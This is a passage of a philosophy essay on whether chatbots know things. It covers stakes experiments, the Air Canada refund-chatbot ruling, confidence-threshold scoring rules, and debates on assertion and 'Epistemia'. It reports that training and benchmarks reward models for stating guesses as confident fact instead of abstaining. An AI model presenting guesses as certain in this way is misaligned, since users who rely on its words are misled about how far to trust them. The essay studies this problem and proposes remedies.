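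Shurakov (2025), in *The Stakes Effect*, found a much larger difference by asking people whether they would take a claim back, a method that comes from Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou. Participants imagined telling a colleague, "I know the bank will be open tomorrow", and then getting a phone call from their partner. In one version, the call was about a sick child and plants that needed watering. In another, the partner said that an important bill was due and the account was nearly empty. In a third, the partner had seen a sign at another branch saying that it no longer opened on Saturdays. The colleague then asked whether they stood by their claim. After the call about the plants, 7% took it back, compared with 53% after the call about the bill and 95% after the call about the sign.

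Some participants may never have thought that they knew, so in a second experiment Shurakov first let people choose between saying "I know" and "I don't know", and continued only with those who chose "I know". After the call about the bill, 43% of them still took it back. In another version, participants had said that the colleague knew, because he remembered a Saturday visit. When the bill turned out to be the participant's problem, 61% took this back, although nothing had changed for the colleague. This result fits contextualism better than Stanley's view, on which knowledge depends on what is at stake for the knower.

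Participants in the first study judged a stranger's remark, while those in the second decided whether to stand by one of their own. Someone may refuse to stand by a claim because she doesn't want to be responsible for what happens next, even if she thinks she knew it. Shurakov believes earlier work has dealt with such explanations, but asking participants "Did you know it when you said it?" would be a more direct test.

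Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to double-check one part of the website against another. When a mistake would be expensive, it may be up to whoever gives the answer, rather than whoever needs it, to take more care.

### Computers that don't give a damn

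The American philosopher John Haugeland was more worried about indifference in the machine itself. "The trouble with artificial intelligence," he wrote, "is that computers don't give a damn." He first made the point about language, arguing that to understand many ordinary stories, a reader needs a life of her own that can go well or badly. In later essays he connected caring with truth. A scientist committed to getting things right won't ignore a measurement that her theory rules out. She checks the instrument and repeats the experiment, and if the result stands, she changes the theory. Someone who didn't care could leave the contradiction unresolved, as Llama-3 appeared to do with its answers about mammals and eggs.

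Cappelen and Dever discuss two objections close to Haugeland's. One is that a model can't feel pleasure or displeasure, and so can't want anything, and the other is that nothing is better or worse for it. They see both as part of a "game of lacks", in which a sceptic names something that models lack and concludes that they have no minds. A defender of machine minds can deny that this thing is necessary for a mind, or that models lack it. Cappelen and Dever also describe reversing such arguments. If only something that cares can know, and ChatGPT knows the capital of France, then ChatGPT cares.

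Reversed this way, the argument will convince only people already sure that ChatGPT knows things, and even they may find it easier to give up the idea that knowing requires caring. Some people lose nearly all their motivation after a brain injury. Such a patient may sit in silence for hours and not mind that her dinner is late, but give her address correctly as soon as someone asks. It would be strange to say that she doesn't know where she lives. Haugeland could reply that she learned her address when she still cared about getting home. That may be true, but it makes caring part of how she learned the address, not something she needs to keep knowing it.

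Caring also makes people check their work and admit when they are unsure. Developers can try to produce the same behavior in a model that doesn't care about anything.

### A penalty for wrong answers

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training currently has the opposite effect. Human raters prefer a full, confident answer over "I don't know", so a model that learns from their ratings learns to sound as if it knows. DeVilling calls the result structural indifference to truth, borrowing from Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. The indifference lies in what the training rewards, so a model can have it without any attitudes.

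DeVilling's paper is a single-author preprint, and it overstates how entrenched the problem is, since the Beam model's developers did reward it for abstaining on questions it couldn't answer. But the paper gives a useful example of a model that gives fifty answers, each with an internal confidence of 70%, and gets thirty-five right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as plain fact, a user who has only its words to go on, as Moffatt did with the airline's chatbot, can't tell how far to trust it.

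In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests encourage guessing. A model typically gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help its score, and the same is true for students taking a multiple-choice exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

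They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" still earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t turns that condition into

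p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

The −pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. So the model does best by answering exactly when its confidence is above the threshold.

For example, if t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that assigns its answer an 80% probability of being right has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20, so it should abstain. The Artificial Analysis index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, uses the same rule with t = 0.5.

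The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. When OpenAI publicized the paper, it compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. O4-mini ranks higher under the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers. If each error subtracted three points, o4-mini would score −201 over a hundred questions and the newer model −56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, although neither had been told about such a penalty.

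An airline could use the same rule to decide when its chatbot should pass a question to a person. Suppose a right answer about refunds saves the customer a phone call worth $10, and a wrong one costs her $650. The penalty is then 65 times the reward, so the threshold t is 65/66, and the chatbot should answer only if it is more than 98% sure. It could be much less sure and still answer a question about where to find the vegetarian menu.

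All this assumes that a model adjusts to the penalty for a wrong answer. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) by asking the same questions while changing the points for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. The models answered too often when the penalty for mistakes was high and refused too often when it was low. They did better when the researchers split the task into steps, such as answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and working out whether to submit the answer. So these models had many of the abilities they needed but often failed to combine them unprompted. Newer models may do this better.

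The rule determines when a model should answer, but not whether it knows the answer. A model that is 80% sure should answer at t = 0.75 but not at t = 0.9, although it has the same information in both cases. Defenders of the traditional view would likewise say that the bill gives Hannah a reason to queue today but doesn't change what she knows about Saturday.

A penalty also need not be a stake for the model. When the penalty appears only in a prompt, the model can follow the rules but has nothing to lose by breaking them. In training, a penalty does have consequences, because it shapes the model's habits, a little as natural selection shaped frogs. Frogs that missed too many flies starved, which is partly why today's frogs see flies so well. But a frog that misses too many flies today will also starve, whereas a finished model keeps the habits that the penalties produced and usually faces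 no more of them. Developers might withdraw a model that makes too many mistakes, but this is a loss for the model only if being in use is good for it, which Haugeland's followers would deny.

### Good informants

People argue about whether a chatbot *knows* the refund rule, even though a customer only needs to find out what the rule is. Edward Craig's *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) offers an explanation. Craig asked what people use the concept of knowledge for, rather than how to define it, and suggested that it began as a way of picking out good informants. People can't find out everything for themselves, so they need informants who are likely to be right about the question, whom they can recognize as likely to be right, and whom they can reach and understand. Because different people need informants for different purposes, the concept gradually became less dependent on any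 one person's needs, so we can now say that a spy knows the plan even if he would never tell us.

A chatbot is easy to reach and understand, but it is much harder to tell when it is likely to be right. A travel agent who isn't sure about a rule may hesitate or ask a colleague, but the Air Canada chatbot stated a wrong rule as readily as it would have stated a right one. If Craig is correct, this is a reason to be reluctant to say that a chatbot knows things, even on subjects where it is reliable. The reluctance should fade as people learn which subjects those are, or as chatbots start to indicate when they are unsure.

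Craig also distinguished an informant from a mere source of information. A friend who arrives with wet hair is a source of information, because I can tell that it's raining by looking at her. She becomes an informant if she tells me that it's raining. Most users treat a chatbot as an informant, since they ask it questions and believe its answers. An engineer who reads the model's internal states with a classifier treats it as a source, like a thermometer. Almotahari (*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, 2025) suggests that even users may be dealing with something like a reliable clock, but adds that some animal signals don't fit neatly on either side of Craig's distinction and may be a better comparison.

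Craig thought that a good informant, unlike a clock, can often work out what the inquirer needs, because the two share a purpose. An employee asked about bereavement fares might realize that the customer hasn't flown yet and tell him to apply before he leaves. A current assistant might well give the same advice, but Almotahari doubts that it would be cooperating with the customer in doing so.

For some purposes the distinction may not matter. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe AI systems that could act as journalists, teachers or scientists. They call such a system an epistemic agent if it can pursue goals related to knowledge without continuous human input and can actively shape the information around it. They leave open whether it has justified beliefs, because they think its effects on people are what matter for ethics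 and safety. This is sensible for someone deciding what to test before releasing a system. But because their definition mentions goals, Haugeland would still ask whether the system wants to reach them or only behaves as if it did.

### Whether a machine can give its word

When a friend says that it's raining, she gives her word that it is, and we can complain if it isn't. Almotahari uses "assertion" for this way of passing on knowledge and argues that present-day models can't do it. The argument has six steps:

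1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for her listener.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To make an assertion, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

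A speaker has discursive respect if she tends to take her listener's goal properly into account when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Respect here means allowing for something, as a boxer allows for an opponent's left hook when planning his next move, rather than admiring it. The idea that conversation depends on cooperation comes from Paul Grice, who held that speakers normally try to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the listener needs.

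The second step is the hardest to accept, because a well-trained assistant does seem to adjust its answers to what a user wants. Almotahari supports it with a claim about fairness. When two people work together and one respects her partner's goals, he ought to respect hers in return, or he is taking advantage of her. If a model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it respect in return. We don't owe it any, so it doesn't have discursive respect for us.

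Many people will agree that they don't owe a chatbot anything, but probably because it doesn't care about them and nothing they do can make things go worse for it. If so, someone who rejects Haugeland's view has little reason to accept the second step. Cappelen and Dever's way of reversing arguments would also apply here, since a person convinced that an assistant cooperates with her could conclude that she does owe it something.

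Defenders of machine assertion often compare a chatbot with an airport loudspeaker. They ask why an announcement that a flight has moved to gate 12 would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer generates it, since passengers learn the same thing and act on it in the same way. Almotahari answers that if the computer's announcement doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way from a person who gives her word.

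Another possible answer is that the airport gives *its* word in both cases. Passengers who miss their flight because the announcement was wrong will complain to the airport or the airline, and neither can excuse itself by saying that the loudspeaker was mistaken. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's reply in much the same way, as a statement by Air Canada. This explains the case without assuming that the chatbot asserted anything. The explanation works less well for a general-purpose assistant. The company that runs it doesn't usually vouch for each answer and may tell users to check important ones, so if the assistant doesn't give its word either, perhaps nobody does.

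Even if Almotahari is right, a model might still know things, because knowing something doesn't require being able to give one's word about it. A guide dog knows the way home but can't promise anyone that the route is correct. The argument is about what happens between a model and its users, so it leaves open whether the model knows anything before someone asks it a question.

### Judging the model or the practice around it

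In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) are concerned about the effect on users. They use the name "Epistemia" for a situation in which a plausible answer replaces the work of judging whether it is true, so that people feel they know something they haven't evaluated. A search engine returns a list of documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer, and the comparison no longer seems necessary. Moffatt's case fits this description quite well, although the chatbot's reply included a link to the correct page.

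They explain the danger by comparing people and models at seven stages of forming a judgement. For example, people begin with what they see and hear in a social setting, while a model begins with text. Given only a transcript, it might treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, when anyone in the room would hear a threat. Other differences concern memory, motivation, causal reasoning, awareness of one's own uncertainty, and values. In their view, a model only moves from one word to a likely next one, and nothing inside it separates true continuations from false ones. They think adding a search tool makes a model more convincing without making it know more.

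The claim that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood is too strong, given the evidence that models have hidden knowledge. And when a search tool brings in a page that corrects an answer, it does more than make the answer look good. But the warning about users doesn't depend on either claim. People could stop checking answers even from a model that was sensitive to truth, and they would probably stop sooner if it was usually right.

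In *Beyond Epistemia* (July 2026), Cabitza and Colombo accepted the warning but objected to the comparison. It sets a person who has colleagues, instruments, libraries and institutions to correct her against a model removed from everything that normally surrounds it. They argued that much of the difference comes from this choice of comparison. People are also often badly calibrated and slow to admit mistakes, and science is reliable largely because other people keep records, repeat experiments and review results. They also did not think that splitting text into tokens is a poor version of human perception, just as the movement of a lawyer's pen is not a poor version of her argument. No description of the pen, however detailed, would show whether the argument is sound.

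One proposal is to judge the whole practice in which people prompt a model, interpret what it writes, check it and act on it. A telescope doesn't see as an astronomer does, but it is indispensable to astronomy because astronomers know how to control it and who is responsible for interpreting the results. The same could be true of a language model. The danger, termed "epistemic schizologia" in the proposal, is that a finished piece of writing can become separated from the checking, criticism and responsibility that would normally make it trustworthy.

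Cabitza and Colombo agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model doesn't understand what it writes or take responsibility for it. They disagree about whether this settles what a model can contribute to other people's knowledge. The practice-centred view is more convincing here, since a library catalogue doesn't understand anything and still helps readers know where the books are.

The view has more trouble accounting for individual knowers. A nurse working alone at night knows how to place a drip, even if she learned it from other people and a hospital supports her. If a practice can explain how she came to know this and she still counts as knowing it, the same could in principle be true of a model. Current assistants also do some of the checking that Cabitza and Colombo assign to the wider practice, since they can run a program or open a second source before they answer. It isn't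 obvious how much of this checking an assistant would have to do to count as more than an instrument.

Responsibility is easier to assign in Moffatt's case. The chatbot's reply linked to the correct rule, and the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the two agreed. The chatbot could not be embarrassed by the mistake or made to pay for it. After Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the reply, an employee noted the problem in February 2023 so that the airline could update the chatbot.
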